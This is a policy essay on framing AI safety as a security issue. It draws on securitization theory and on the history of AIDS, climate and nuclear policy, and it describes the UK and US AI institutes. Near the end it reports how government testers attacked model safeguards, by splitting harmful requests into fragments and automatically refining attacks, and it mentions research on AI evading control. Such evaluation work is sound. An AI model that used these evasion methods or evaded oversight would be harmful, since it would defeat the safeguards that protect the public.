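A government that treats the problem as a security threat asks who might use the model against the country, and settles on a hostile state's intelligence service. It limits the model to staff with security clearance, guards the weights against theft and warns the hostile state that it will retaliate. Officials may also keep the flaw in the hospitals' software secret, leaving the hospitals exposed, because the hostile state's ministries use the same program and the government's own spies could exploit the flaw there.

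If the government treats the problem as a risk rather than a security threat, it asks why one flaw can endanger so many hospitals. It may find that they run old software, have nobody to install fixes and keep no offline copies of patients' records. Officials then report the flaw to the software's maker at once, give people who maintain important software early access to the model, and pay for fixes. They also make hospitals practise working without computers. The attacker's identity hardly matters, and the work never ends because new models and software keep arriving.

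If legislators treat the problem as an ordinary trade-off, they ask who should pay, since a hospital that spends more on software has less for nurses. They might make software companies liable for any flaw that an available AI model could have found, subsidize small firms that cannot afford the checks, or accept that some repairs will be slow. Companies, hospitals and patients' groups all lobby, and the next parliament can change the result.

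A government can guard the weights and pay for repairs at the same time, but it cannot both hide the hospital flaw and report it. An office that used to report flaws could move into an intelligence agency, receive a larger budget and start keeping them secret.

Managing a problem as a risk also has drawbacks. Barquet and colleagues studied how four cities in the Netherlands, Sweden and Norway were preparing for floods and other effects of climate change. In all four, treating this work as a technical matter of risk took it out of political debate and drew attention away from wider social questions and more ambitious changes. An AI testing office could likewise become very good at measuring whether a model finds flaws while nobody asks whether the company should build a stronger model.

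A shock does not have to lead to emergency powers. According to the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), extreme weather in 2005 moved Swedish climate adaptation from a non-political issue towards risk management.

### Deudney's case against the security label

In the late 1980s several American writers proposed widening the definition of national security to include environmental damage. The best known was Jessica Tuchman Mathews. The political scientist Daniel Deudney replied in 1990 with "The Case against Linking Environmental Degradation and National Security" and published a shorter version the next year.

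Deudney argued that war and pollution have little in common. War is deliberate, while pollution is mostly a side effect of farming, building and manufacturing. Pollution also isn't a particularly national problem, because polluters and victims often live in the same country and much of the damage crosses borders. Both can kill, but so can disease and old age, and the term "security threat" is no use for analysis if it covers everything harmful.

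Armed forces are also poorly suited to protecting the environment. They are secretive and hierarchical, and they train people to destroy things. Protecting the environment means changing how almost everyone builds, farms and disposes of waste, so it depends on the cooperation of people outside military command.

Deudney worried most about nationalism. The idea of national security gets its emotional force from war and from the division between "us" and "them", whereas pollution is largely something we do to ourselves. Americans who learned to see environmental damage as a foreign threat might care more about forests in Brazil than about the ones their own country had cut down. That resentment would make international agreements harder to reach. Deudney accepted that security language creates urgency and a willingness to make sacrifices, but doubted that either would last. Deudney also warned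 that crash programmes can be bad ones, citing the American attempt to develop synthetic fuels during the 1970s energy crisis.

Nearly twenty years later, CNAS's *Reading Old Magazines* (2009) declared Mathews the winner. CNAS, a Washington think tank with its own programme on natural resources and security, pointed out that Congress and the executive branch increasingly required the armed forces to plan for environmental problems. An earlier Wilson Center report lists offices that the Clinton administration had created for this purpose, including one for environmental security in the Department of Defense. This shows that the state adopted the label, but not that forests or the climate benefited, because the offices would remain even if the cause had lost its substance. CNAS's argument about resources is stronger. Deudney expected industry to find substitutes for almost any scarce material,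 and CNAS replied that some materials essential to modern defence electronics, such as indium, are hard to replace.

Deudney's objection applies to some AI risks more than others. Security agencies exist to deal with deliberate, organized and hostile opponents, such as a foreign intelligence service that uses a model to attack a power station. Accidents and loss of control are closer to pollution, because they would be by-products of projects that a country's own companies and armed forces want. The security frame fits loss of control poorly even if an AI system out of human control counts as an enemy. Threats of retaliation are of little use against a system that a domestic company is still training, and once the system behaves like an enemy, prevention has already failed.

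### Securing humanity

Advocates can try to avoid nationalism by naming humanity as the thing to protect. Buzan and Wæver called securitization on this scale macrosecuritization, and developed the idea in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009). They argued that security politics happens mostly between states and similar groups, partly because such groups can easily cast each other as threats. Advocates who speak for the whole world have trouble finding an audience. They have no equivalent of the parliament that the interior minister in the earlier example could ask for a vote.

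The political scientist Nathan Sears developed a theory of why macrosecuritization fails. Without a world government, the most powerful states decide whether to take extraordinary measures against a danger to everyone. Inside each of their governments, the view that a technology threatens all of humanity competes with the fear that a rival will gain an advantage from it. When fear of the rival prevails, each government builds up its own power, even if this makes the common danger worse.

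Sears named three influences on which account wins: the stability of the balance of power between leading states, the strength of the domestic groups promoting each account, and what political leaders believe about threats. The theory draws on the failed plan for international control of atomic energy in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and AI since 2014. It also implies that when AI safety advocates warn a government about a foreign competitor, they might win stricter testing at home, but they also strengthen the account that blocks agreement abroad.

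There are also explanations other than rivalry. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* agrees that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded, but attributes the failures to a conflict between the claim that humanity might end and the modern expectation of an open-ended future, on which the system of sovereign states also rests. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (2025) emphasizes the settled sense of identity that states get from the routine of nuclear deterrence. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) asks how states come to adopt a technology as dangerous as the atomic bomb and then become tied to it.

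If rivalry between the great powers is the main obstacle to an agreement on AI, the agreement has to wait for better relations or help bring them about. If lock-in matters more, governments urgently need to set limits before their armed forces come to depend on the technology. Either way, governments can sometimes cooperate without a shared emergency, as they did over the ozone layer.

Sears also proposed "existential security", a policy framework that makes humankind the thing to be protected. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, welcomed the attempt but saw a danger in it. Somebody has to decide who counts as humanity, what threatens it and which measures will protect it. In practice this is likely to be a small security elite in states that are already powerful, and its interests can then be mistaken for everyone's. For example, the leading AI countries might forbid all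 others to train frontier models while continuing to train their own. The ban could make a catastrophe less likely and also entrench their lead.

Hobson and Corry also warn against treating threats and risks as the same. A threat can justify emergency measures, but it is usually specific and may pass. Risks are everywhere and do not end, so a government that responds to them with emergency measures may never find a reason to stop. For example, they read the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" as leading towards global surveillance and police action before any crime. They show how a claim to protect humanity could extend power, but not how often it would, and they leave open what a better framework would look like.

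### The case for using the label

People who know these objections may still want the security label, because it brings speed, money and priority. A ministry can act without waiting for the next budget when officials believe that lives depend on it, and claims about survival take priority over most others. In a modest example from environmental policy, Congress adopted a $200 million proposal around 1990 from Senator Sam Nunn, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, to use military facilities for environmental monitoring and research.

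Treating AI safety as a security issue can also attract politicians who dislike regulation. A legislator who would reject a testing rule as a burden on business may accept it as protection against foreign hackers. The AI Kill Switch Act has sponsors from both parties, which fits this argument, but it has only two sponsors, far short of a majority.

Wide support can still push policy in the wrong direction. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Greening of National Security?* cites a critic, Levy, who warned that the public is poor at judging which environmental risks are most serious. Levy feared that if every international environmental problem became a security matter, public pressure would lead policymakers to focus on the wrong ones. An AI policy that relied on alarm might similarly favour the risks that make the most frightening headlines.

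Urgent action need not be secretive or authoritarian. Morsut and Engen say that people generally saw COVID-19 restrictions as legitimate because the authorities explained them openly, though they class the restrictions as risk measures rather than security measures. In *Transformative securitization*, Holm compares responses to the pandemic, climate change and the war in Ukraine. Some responses strengthened executives and narrowed debate, while others, especially on climate, involved citizens and focused on the longer term.

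Rita Floyd, who works on the ethics of security, has tried to specify when a government may use exceptional measures and when it must. *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* borrows from the ethics of war. Exceptional measures are permissible only if the government has a just cause and the right intention, and if the measures are proportionate and look more likely to succeed than any less harmful option. The just cause depends on an objective existential threat. E-International Relations' *Climate Change, Environmental Security Studies and the Morality of Climate Security* quotes Floyd's definition of such a threat as one that endangers the survival of an actor or an order, whether or not anyone has noticed it. An audience's acceptance can make something a security issue, as the Copenhagen School holds, but on Floyd's account it cannot make the response right.

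For exceptional measures to be a duty, the government must normally also have tried less harmful options at least once and seen them fail. Floyd argues that even if emergency measures already seem the best option, the government isn't yet obliged to take them, because a trial gives better evidence than a forecast and governments should keep some freedom of choice while the evidence is uncertain. Even an unsuccessful trial may shrink the problem. No trial is needed when the evidence is already strong enough, so a country under missile attack doesn't have to try diplomacy first.

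Under Floyd's conditions, a government would usually have to pass an ordinary AI testing law and see whether companies obey it before claiming emergency powers. That order makes sense for fraud and most cyberattacks, because a country can survive the failure and learn from it. It makes less sense for loss of control over AI, where the first failure could be catastrophic. Floyd's exception might apply, but only with strong evidence that ordinary measures would fail, and experts dispute whether they would.

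### Predictions for AI policy

These arguments lead to predictions about what happens when an AI safety body joins a security ministry or takes on a security mission. A fair test of those predictions has to allow for other causes. For instance, companies may demand secrecy to protect their products, and a new government may dislike the body for unrelated reasons.

- Secrecy: the body will publish less, even about findings that would not help an attacker, such as how often a model deceives its users. If it holds back only dangerous methods and details, the prediction is wrong.
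- Executive discretion: ministers and officials will settle more questions through orders, private agreements and unpublished criteria, with less control by legislatures and courts. A law that sets public criteria and allows appeals would count against this, however strong the powers it granted.
- The search for an adversary: staff and money will move towards dangers with a hostile person or state behind them, and away from accidents and loss of control. The body will also treat a fault in a foreign model as more serious than the same fault in a domestic one. Equal tests with equal consequences for both would be good evidence to the contrary.

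## What did security framing do for AIDS, climate and nuclear policy?

AIDS campaigners, climate diplomats and atomic scientists all told governments that their problem threatened security. Enough time has passed to check the predictions about secrecy, executive discretion and the search for an adversary. Unlike AIDS, nuclear technology was something governments wanted for themselves, and this difference matters for AI.

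### AIDS

In January 2000 US Vice President Al Gore chaired a UN Security Council meeting on AIDS in Africa. That July the Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1308 (2000)*, which the United States had sponsored. According to the United Nations (2000), it was the Council's first resolution on a health issue. In the preamble, members stressed that the pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security". The resolution's requests for action were modest. They dealt mostly with peacekeepers, to whom governments should offer training, counselling and voluntary tests, and did not oblige anyone to pay for treatment.

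The large sums came three years later, in January 2003, when President George W. Bush asked Congress for $15 billion to put 2 million people in Africa and the Caribbean on antiretroviral drugs. Many economists then thought this a poor use of aid, according to Asterisk's *PEPFAR and the Costs of Cost-Benefit Analysis*. The programme became the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, or PEPFAR. KFF, a US health policy research organization, reports in *The U.S. President’s Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR)* (2026) that American spending on HIV programmes in other countries rose from $822 million in 2003 to a peak of $5 billion in 2010. Congress has provided more than $130 billion since 2004, including contributions to international funds. PEPFAR supported treatment for 20.6 million people in 2024 and, by its own estimate, has saved 26 million lives.

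In *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (2006), the international relations scholar Stefan Elbe accepted that framing AIDS as a security issue could bring attention and money, but he also set out the risks. The framing could move the response from civil society to armies and intelligence services, which have the power to override the civil liberties of people with HIV. It could make help depend on the donor's national interest rather than altruism. Governments might treat soldiers and elites first, since they matter most to security. And describing the illness as an overwhelming threat would undo years of work to make it seem ordinary.

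PEPFAR mostly avoided the military dangers. A coordinator in the State Department ran it, civilian agencies did most of the work, and the patients were overwhelmingly civilians. It also published unusually detailed data, which counts against the prediction about secrecy. Its early distortions had other origins: an interim assessment by the Carnegie Council found that US economic interests and conservative Christian views had heavily influenced the programmes. Congress recommended that a fifth of the money go to prevention, and at least a third of the prevention money to promoting abstinence until marriage. The abstinence share became compulsory in 2006, and Congress dropped it two years later.

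Elbe's warning about national interest looks more convincing now than it did for most of PEPFAR's history. In early 2025 the second Trump administration froze foreign aid, then let PEPFAR continue only a limited set of services. It also dissolved the aid agency USAID, which had run more of PEPFAR than any other part of government. In September the U.S. State Department published its *America First Global Health Strategy* (2025), which promises to make America "safer, stronger, and more prosperous". Safety there means detecting outbreaks within seven days and keeping them out of the United States. That is a sensible aim for Ebola, but it gives little reason to treat someone in Zambia who has had HIV for ten years. The strategy also treats China as an adversary, presenting health aid as a way to compete with it and to promote American companies' products.

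Treatment has survived better than prevention. Kates, Rouw and Nandakumar (2026), in *What We Know from the Latest PEPFAR Data*, compared the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year with the same quarter a year earlier:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on treatment | 20.4 million | 20.3 million | About the same |
| People starting treatment | 463,500 | 389,100 | −16% |
| People tested for HIV | 23.7 million | 19.6 million | −17% |
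| People starting preventive drugs | 659,400 | 388,000 | −41% |

Reported services for adolescent girls and young women fell by 86%, but the government had made reporting on them optional, so the real fall may be smaller. PEPFAR stopped reporting on prevention among groups such as gay men and prisoners. The State Department did not release data for the first three quarters of the year, citing problems with reporting and implementation. Kates and colleagues point out that a fall in positive tests could now mean either fewer infections or fewer people getting tested.

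Congress has protected the programme's budget more than its operations. It refused the administration's proposed cut and provided close to $6 billion for 2026, but clinics and charities said the money reached them irregularly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pushes back on claims that cuts to global HIV program*. *Millions who rely on US-funded HIV/AIDS programs face uncertainty as financial cliff looms* (Kent, 2026) reported in July that 120 awards for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's HIV work would expire in September, with no concrete system to replace them. The House of Representatives' spending bill for 2027 would cut the main HIV programmes by a further 8%, according to a KFF calculation in the Bush Center's *Global Health Update* (2026). Under the new strategy, the United States signs a five-year agreement with each country and expects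 most of the 71 countries that PEPFAR supports to manage without American money by the time the agreements end, according to Brookings' *The new America First Global Health Strategy could erode years of progress*. Across all donors, international HIV aid fell by 18% in 2025, according to UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026).

The administration cut this aid while insisting that global health served the national interest. Think Global Health's *The New America First Global Health Strategy* contrasts that claim with the government's actions over the preceding seven months, which also included leaving the World Health Organization. Appealing to the national interest gives a programme some protection, but it also lets each new government decide what that interest is.

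By 2007, research had weakened the factual case for treating AIDS as a security threat. *HIV/aids and security* (McInnes, 2006) examined the Security Council's claims that AIDS endangered internal stability, national security and peacekeepers, and that war spread the disease. It found that the evidence was less clear than the Council had suggested and varied from case to case. The next year, a study in *The Lancet* by Paul Spiegel and colleagues found no sign that conflict had raised HIV infection rates in seven African countries affected by it. The State Department now cites a 40% fall in political instability in PEPFAR countries from 2004 to 2011, compared with 3% in other countries in the region. That comparison cannot separate the effect of AIDS treatment from other differences between the two groups.

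In *HIV/AIDS and securitization theory* (2013), Colin McInnes and Simon Rushton argued that governments had only partly accepted the claim that AIDS was a security threat, and that such a claim can lose support when evidence contradicts it. In *Framing AIDS*, Rushton examined four major international statements on the disease and compared the security framing with two others, which present AIDS as a problem of development or of human rights. Donors who had never believed the security argument could therefore support treatment for other reasons, which made support for treatment less vulnerable when the evidence changed.

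Andrews, in *PEPFAR* (2025), credits the link to national security with putting AIDS on the global agenda, but concludes that a moral imperative drove Bush's decision to create PEPFAR. Andrews interviewed 14 people involved in such policies, including ambassadors, scientists and activists. The order of events supports the conclusion about Bush's decision. In 2001 the secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the health secretary that AIDS was a national security matter, and the president agreed, but little happened. By the end of 2002 generic drugs had become far cheaper, and Christian conservatives, whose votes Bush needed, had taken up the cause.

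In his speech, Bush argued for invading Iraq on security grounds but called the AIDS plan "a work of mercy". The choice of countries only partly matched security priorities. In 2002 US intelligence analysts named Nigeria, Ethiopia, Russia, India and China as the large countries where AIDS would matter most strategically. PEPFAR's first group of focus countries included Nigeria and Ethiopia but not the other three. In 2005 Bush also started a $1.2 billion programme against malaria, which had never been the subject of a Security Council resolution. Without the security framing, the United States would probably still have started a large AIDS programme, though perhaps somewhat later or smaller.

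### Climate change

Britain used its presidency of the UN Security Council in April 2007 to hold the Council's first debate on climate change. The foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, argued that droughts, floods and migration would cause conflict. Pacific island states agreed and compared the danger they faced to guns and bombs. China replied that the Council had neither the expertise nor the right to decide climate policy. Many developing countries feared that the Council, where five powers hold a veto, would take the subject away from negotiations that include every country. The same month, eleven retired American generals and admirals called climate change a "threat multiplier", meaning that it makes existing causes of conflict worse.

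The Council has taken only small steps since. In 2011 it agreed a statement that climate change might aggravate existing threats in the long run, and in 2017 it mentioned the climate in a resolution on the Lake Chad region. In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed the first general resolution on the subject. It would have asked the Secretary-General to include climate risks in the UN's conflict prevention work and to report back within two years, but it would not have required any country to cut emissions. Although 113 states sponsored the draft and 12 Council members voted for it, Russia vetoed it, India also voted against it and China abstained. India objected that rich countries were turning climate policy into a security matter while failing to deliver the climate finance they had promised.

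The evidence linking climate to conflict was again weaker than the speeches suggested. In 2019 Katharine Mach and colleagues asked eleven experts, who had often disagreed in print, how much climate had affected armed conflict within countries. Their best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of the risk over the past century, and they ranked poverty and weak states as more important causes. But they expected the effect to grow as the planet warms.

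In the United States, the armed forces mostly took climate security to mean protecting themselves. The Pentagon requested about $3.1 billion for climate work in 2023, or roughly 0.4% of its budget. About $2 billion of that was to help bases withstand storms, floods and heat. Most of the rest was for research and technology, including vehicles that burn less fuel. That work may cut emissions a little, but commanders also had a military reason to want it, since insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan had attacked fuel convoys.

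The claim that security framing sent money to borders is harder to support. The Transnational Institute, a research group that campaigns against militarized borders, calculated in 2021 that seven rich, high-emitting countries spent about $33 billion a year on border and immigration enforcement between 2013 and 2018, and about $14 billion a year on helping poorer countries with climate change. The figures are strong evidence of those governments' priorities. But the governments had many reasons to spend on borders, such as the arrival of refugees from the war in Syria. Most of this spending would have happened even if nobody had linked the climate to security.

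Europe is the best example of a security argument helping to cut emissions. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union set out to stop buying Russian gas, and the next year its members agreed that renewable sources should supply 42.5% of the EU's energy by 2030, up from the 40% the European Commission had proposed before the invasion. Germany declared in law that renewable energy served public security, which gave wind farms more weight against objections from neighbours and conservation authorities. In 2024 German authorities approved about 14 gigawatts of onshore wind turbines, a record, though other reforms to the permit system also helped.

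The security argument in that case was about Russia rather than the climate, which explains both its strength and its limits. Wind turbines reduced dependence on Russia, but so did terminals for liquefied gas, and Germany built its first in well under a year. It also restarted old coal-fired power stations for two winters. Officials concentrated on a hostile state, as Deudney had warned security framing in general would lead them to do, and the climate benefited when the quickest way to hurt Russia or avoid relying on it happened to be clean.

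Little of the American effort survived a change of government. In March 2025 the US intelligence agencies left climate change out of their annual threat assessment for the first time in more than a decade, and the defence secretary cancelled climate programmes and studies. Some of the repairs to military bases are likely to continue under another name, because the bases still flood.

Few, if any, major emissions cuts appear to have depended on describing climate change itself as a security threat. Governments reached the 2015 Paris Agreement through the ordinary UN climate talks, and industrial policy made solar panels cheap. The Security Council's debates gave small island states a larger audience, and peacekeeping missions now have some climate advisers. Supporters of the framing can fairly reply that it was never fully tried, because Russia blocked even the mild version.

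### Nuclear energy

Some of the scientists who built the first atomic bombs argued for international control of nuclear energy before the war with Japan had ended. They saw the bomb as a threat to humanity as a whole, because they expected other countries to have it within a few years and knew of no defence against it. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority turned the idea into a plan. An international authority would own or control uranium mines and every plant that could produce material for a bomb, leaving safer activities to individual countries. Any national plant of this kind would break the rules, so inspectors would not have to judge whether its purpose was peaceful.

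Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman appointed to present the plan to a new UN commission, added penalties that no country could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed instead that countries first ban and destroy nuclear weapons and then discuss control. Neither side would act first because it didn't trust the other to follow. The Americans tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, so the plan lacked the support of the country it most needed to bind. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

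The plan's failure fits Sears's theory that fear of a rival defeats the claim to protect everyone, but different wording probably wouldn't have saved it. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb. The plan would have opened the Soviet Union, a closed society, to foreign inspectors while only the United States knew how to make the weapon. Baruch's penalties gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse, though probably not its main one.

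At home, scientists won an apparent victory when Congress rejected a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in atomic energy. Congress instead created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), run by five civilian commissioners. In 1947 the AEC took over the army's nuclear laboratories and factories and continued making bombs. By 1967 the United States had about 31,000 nuclear warheads. A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and required the AEC, which was still building weapons, both to promote the new industry and to protect the public from it, including by deciding whether reactors were safe.

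Secrecy soon spread from weapons designs to the hazards of testing. The AEC tested bombs in the Nevada desert from 1951, and after Kodak complained that fallout was spoiling its film, the agency began to warn film manufacturers before tests. It did not warn the dairies and families downwind, who were told in an official booklet not to worry about fallout. In 1997 the US National Cancer Institute published estimates of the radioactive iodine people had absorbed, much of it through milk. Researchers calculated from those doses that the tests would cause between 11,000 and 212,000 cases of thyroid cancer. Withholding the warning did not keep any weapons design from the Soviet Union, but it spared the AEC a public argument about its tests.

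The agency treated civilian accidents similarly. In 1957 it published an estimate that the worst reactor accident might kill 3,400 people. A 1965 update that accounted for larger reactors put the figure as high as 45,000. The AEC left the update unpublished until 1973, when critics threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act. Companies and the public were deciding where to build reactors during those eight years, though officials could reasonably say that such an accident was extremely unlikely and that readers would fixate on the number.

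The best-documented conflict between safety and promotion was over emergency cooling. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt within minutes or hours unless another system floods the core. In the small reactors of the 1950s, a strong containment building would probably have held the melted fuel. By the late 1960s, companies were ordering reactors so large that melted fuel might break through the containment. Preventing a release of radiation therefore depended heavily on emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested at full scale.

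In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model with electrically heated rods. Most of the emergency water left through the broken pipe with the escaping steam and never reached the rods. The AEC replied, with some justification, that the model was too unlike a real reactor to settle the question. The larger test reactor that could have settled it had been planned since the early 1960s but was years behind schedule. Milton Shaw, who controlled safety research, also ran the AEC's programme to develop new reactors, and gave priority to a design that would produce more fuel than it used.

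The AEC's regulatory staff therefore depended on a promoter of nuclear power for the research they needed. On 1 June 1971 two of them, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, wrote that nobody could yet predict the cooling systems' performance confidently enough to license reactors. They advised against the interim safety rules the AEC was preparing, but the agency issued them later that month.

Opponents of nuclear power forced a public hearing, which began in January 1972. The AEC had expected it to last about six weeks, but it took 125 days of sessions and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Under questioning by lawyers for the Union of Concerned Scientists and other groups, engineers from the AEC's own laboratories said they doubted the interim rules, and internal papers such as Rosen and Colmar's became public. In December 1973 the AEC adopted stricter rules. Among other changes,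 it lowered the temperature limit for the metal around the fuel in such an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 degrees Celsius).

Dissent inside the system could put a career at risk. Alvin Weinberg, the director of the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had pressed for more safety research. He later recalled that Chet Holifield, a powerful congressman on the committee that oversaw the AEC, suggested that anyone so worried about reactor safety should leave nuclear energy. Weinberg lost the directorship in 1973. This is Weinberg's own account, and he had also championed a rival to Shaw's preferred reactor, so safety was probably not the only reason he lost the job.

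The large test reactor finally ran its first nuclear test in late 1978, and the fuel stayed cooler than the official calculations had predicted. Emergency cooling worked better than the critics had feared. Rosen and Colmar were still right about what the AEC knew in 1971, because it was licensing reactors based on a result it did not yet have.

Congress split the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The cooling hearings had made the AEC's conflict of interest hard to deny, and in 1971 the courts had rebuked it for neglecting the environmental effects of power stations. But the timing owed more to the Arab oil embargo of 1973. President Nixon wanted a single agency to develop new sources of energy, and keeping the regulators inside it would have been hard to defend. From January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed civilian reactors, while weapons and energy research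 went to another agency and, in 1977, to the new Department of Energy.

The split did not immediately change how regulators behaved, since the NRC began with the AEC's staff and rules. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, the operators misread their instruments, and about half the core melted. A similar valve had stuck at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, but the NRC had not made sure that other operators learned of it. President Carter's commission on the accident found that some of the AEC's old philosophy of promoting nuclear power still influenced the NRC.

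The NRC became tougher afterwards, with inspectors based at every plant and better training for operators. Its record since then is good but not perfect. In 2001 its staff wanted to shut down the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio early to check for cracks, but they let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern for the owner's finances had influenced the decision to wait.

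Safety improved more at power stations, where an outside regulator could refuse a licence, than at the weapons plants, which the split left without one. The Department of Energy both ran the weapons plants and judged their safety, largely in secret. In 1989 federal agents raided its Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made plutonium parts for bombs, and the contractor later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. Congress had created a safety board for the weapons plants the year before, but the board can only make recommendations. The department's bill for cleaning up its sites now exceeds $500 billion. The comparison is rough because many of the weapons plants were older and dirtier than any power station, so the missing regulator doesn't account for the whole difference.

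Japan had no nuclear weapons, but until 2012 its nuclear safety regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary inquiry into the 2011 Fukushima disaster found that regulators and the industry had colluded. The wish for electricity and growth is evidently enough to compromise a regulator, even without military needs. In the United States, those needs made the problem worse by adding secrecy and making it almost impossible to stop production.

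The separation has also begun to weaken. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its radiation limits, and gave the Department of Energy a larger role in approving test reactors. A month later he dismissed one of the NRC's five commissioners. Supporters argue that the NRC had become so cautious that it kept out reactors safer than the coal plants they would replace. Congress had already passed a law in 2024, with support from both parties, to speed up licensing.

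### The cases by the five checks

| Check | AIDS (PEPFAR) | Climate security | Nuclear energy (AEC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Treatment and prevention, with prevention much reduced since 2025 | Conflict, military bases and energy supply, but rarely emissions themselves | Safety alongside weapons and power, without international control |
| Strength | Enough money to treat 20 million people | Mild statements, with strong measures only against Russian fuel | Binding licences, but interim rules that its own experts doubted |
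| Priority | Treatment largely survived the aid cuts, but prevention did not | Gas and coal came first when supplies were short | Production and promotion usually came first |
| Independence | A coordinator inside the State Department, with no nominee by May 2026 | No body of its own | None until Congress created the NRC |
| Openness | Detailed public data until 2025, partial since | Mostly public | Secrecy about accidents and fallout as well as weapons |

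Three cases cannot show how often security framing succeeds. These three are well known because something dramatic happened in each, and advocates' failed attempts to have an issue treated as a security matter leave fewer records. AIDS had an effective treatment that was becoming cheap, and climate change had no equivalent in 2007, so the difference in funding may have little to do with how advocates described either problem. Nuclear technology was itself a weapon, and there was no similar agency overseeing a non-weapon technology to compare with the AEC, so the effect of the framing cannot be separated from the effect of the weapon.

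The cases also differ in how closely they resemble AI. AI companies sell a product that armed forces and treasuries both want, so regulating them is more like regulating reactors than providing AIDS treatment. But most frontier models belong to private firms, whereas in 1946 the US government owned the bombs, the factories and nearly everything known about them. A firmer conclusion would require comparing many issues, including some whose advocates avoided security language, and recording what each government planned to do before anyone called the problem a threat.

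## What changed when AI safety institutes became security bodies?

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023, and that month the British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute. In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models together, and by the end of the year they had published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, according to the British institute's blog. Both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The British institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. CAISI remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department.

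| | AISI (United Kingdom) | CAISI (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Founding purpose | Test advanced AI and study its risks, from bias and misinformation to loss of control | Develop tests and standards for AI, and study both emerging risks and known harms |
| Yearly budget | £66 million | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, up from about 30 in May 2024 | A very small team, with no permanent head since July 2026 |
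| Power to compel testing or block a release | None | None |
| Stated scope since 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks and crime, with loss of control in its research programme | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and foreign AI |

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts the American center's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, although most leading AI companies are American. UK AISI reports its own budget and staff numbers.

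### What the testers do

In pre-release testing, a company lets government staff use a model before launching it. The staff test how much a malicious user could do with it and whether its safeguards would prevent that.

Testers usually switch off a model's safeguards to measure its ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one such test, a simulated company network of about 20 machines called "The Last Ones". Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network has no defenders and sets off no alarms, so a model that completes the attack might still fail against a well-run company.

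Institute staff test safeguards by attacking them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers broke harmful requests into harmless-looking fragments and built software that kept refining an attack until it worked. Anthropic used the results to improve its filters. OpenAI reports similar joint work on safeguards against biological misuse, and Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced agreements with both institutes to test its models. Companies have a reason to cooperate because they get free expert help and can still launch when they choose.

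### Britain: a narrower announcement than programme

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of serious risks. The institute would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory, and its new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office (the interior ministry). The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start.

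At the 2023 launch, however, the government had promised to examine social harms such as bias and misinformation as well as extreme risks. The 2025 announcement did not mention loss of control either, so it would have been reasonable to expect that subject to be dropped next.

The institute kept working on loss of control. Within a month it published its approach to technical solutions for both this and misuse. Its current research areas include alignment (making systems behave as intended), control (overseeing systems that may not be aligned), autonomy (whether systems can copy themselves or evade control) and human influence.

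AISI's blog allows a rough check of whether its published work followed the announcement or the programme. The table below sorts every post from the year before and the year after the renaming by the main subject of its title and one-line summary. Some posts have no date, but their position in the chronological list shows which year they belong to.

| Main subject of the post | 14 Feb 2024 to 13 Feb 2025 | 14 Feb 2025 to 13 Feb 2026 |
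|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, including alignment, control and autonomy | 2 | 7 |
| Misuse of models, and safeguards against it | 2 | 5 |
| Crime | 0 | 2 |
| Effects on people and society | 1 | 4 |
| Testing methods, and tests covering several risks | 10 | 8 |
| Plans, partnerships, grants and other news | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 23 | 33 |

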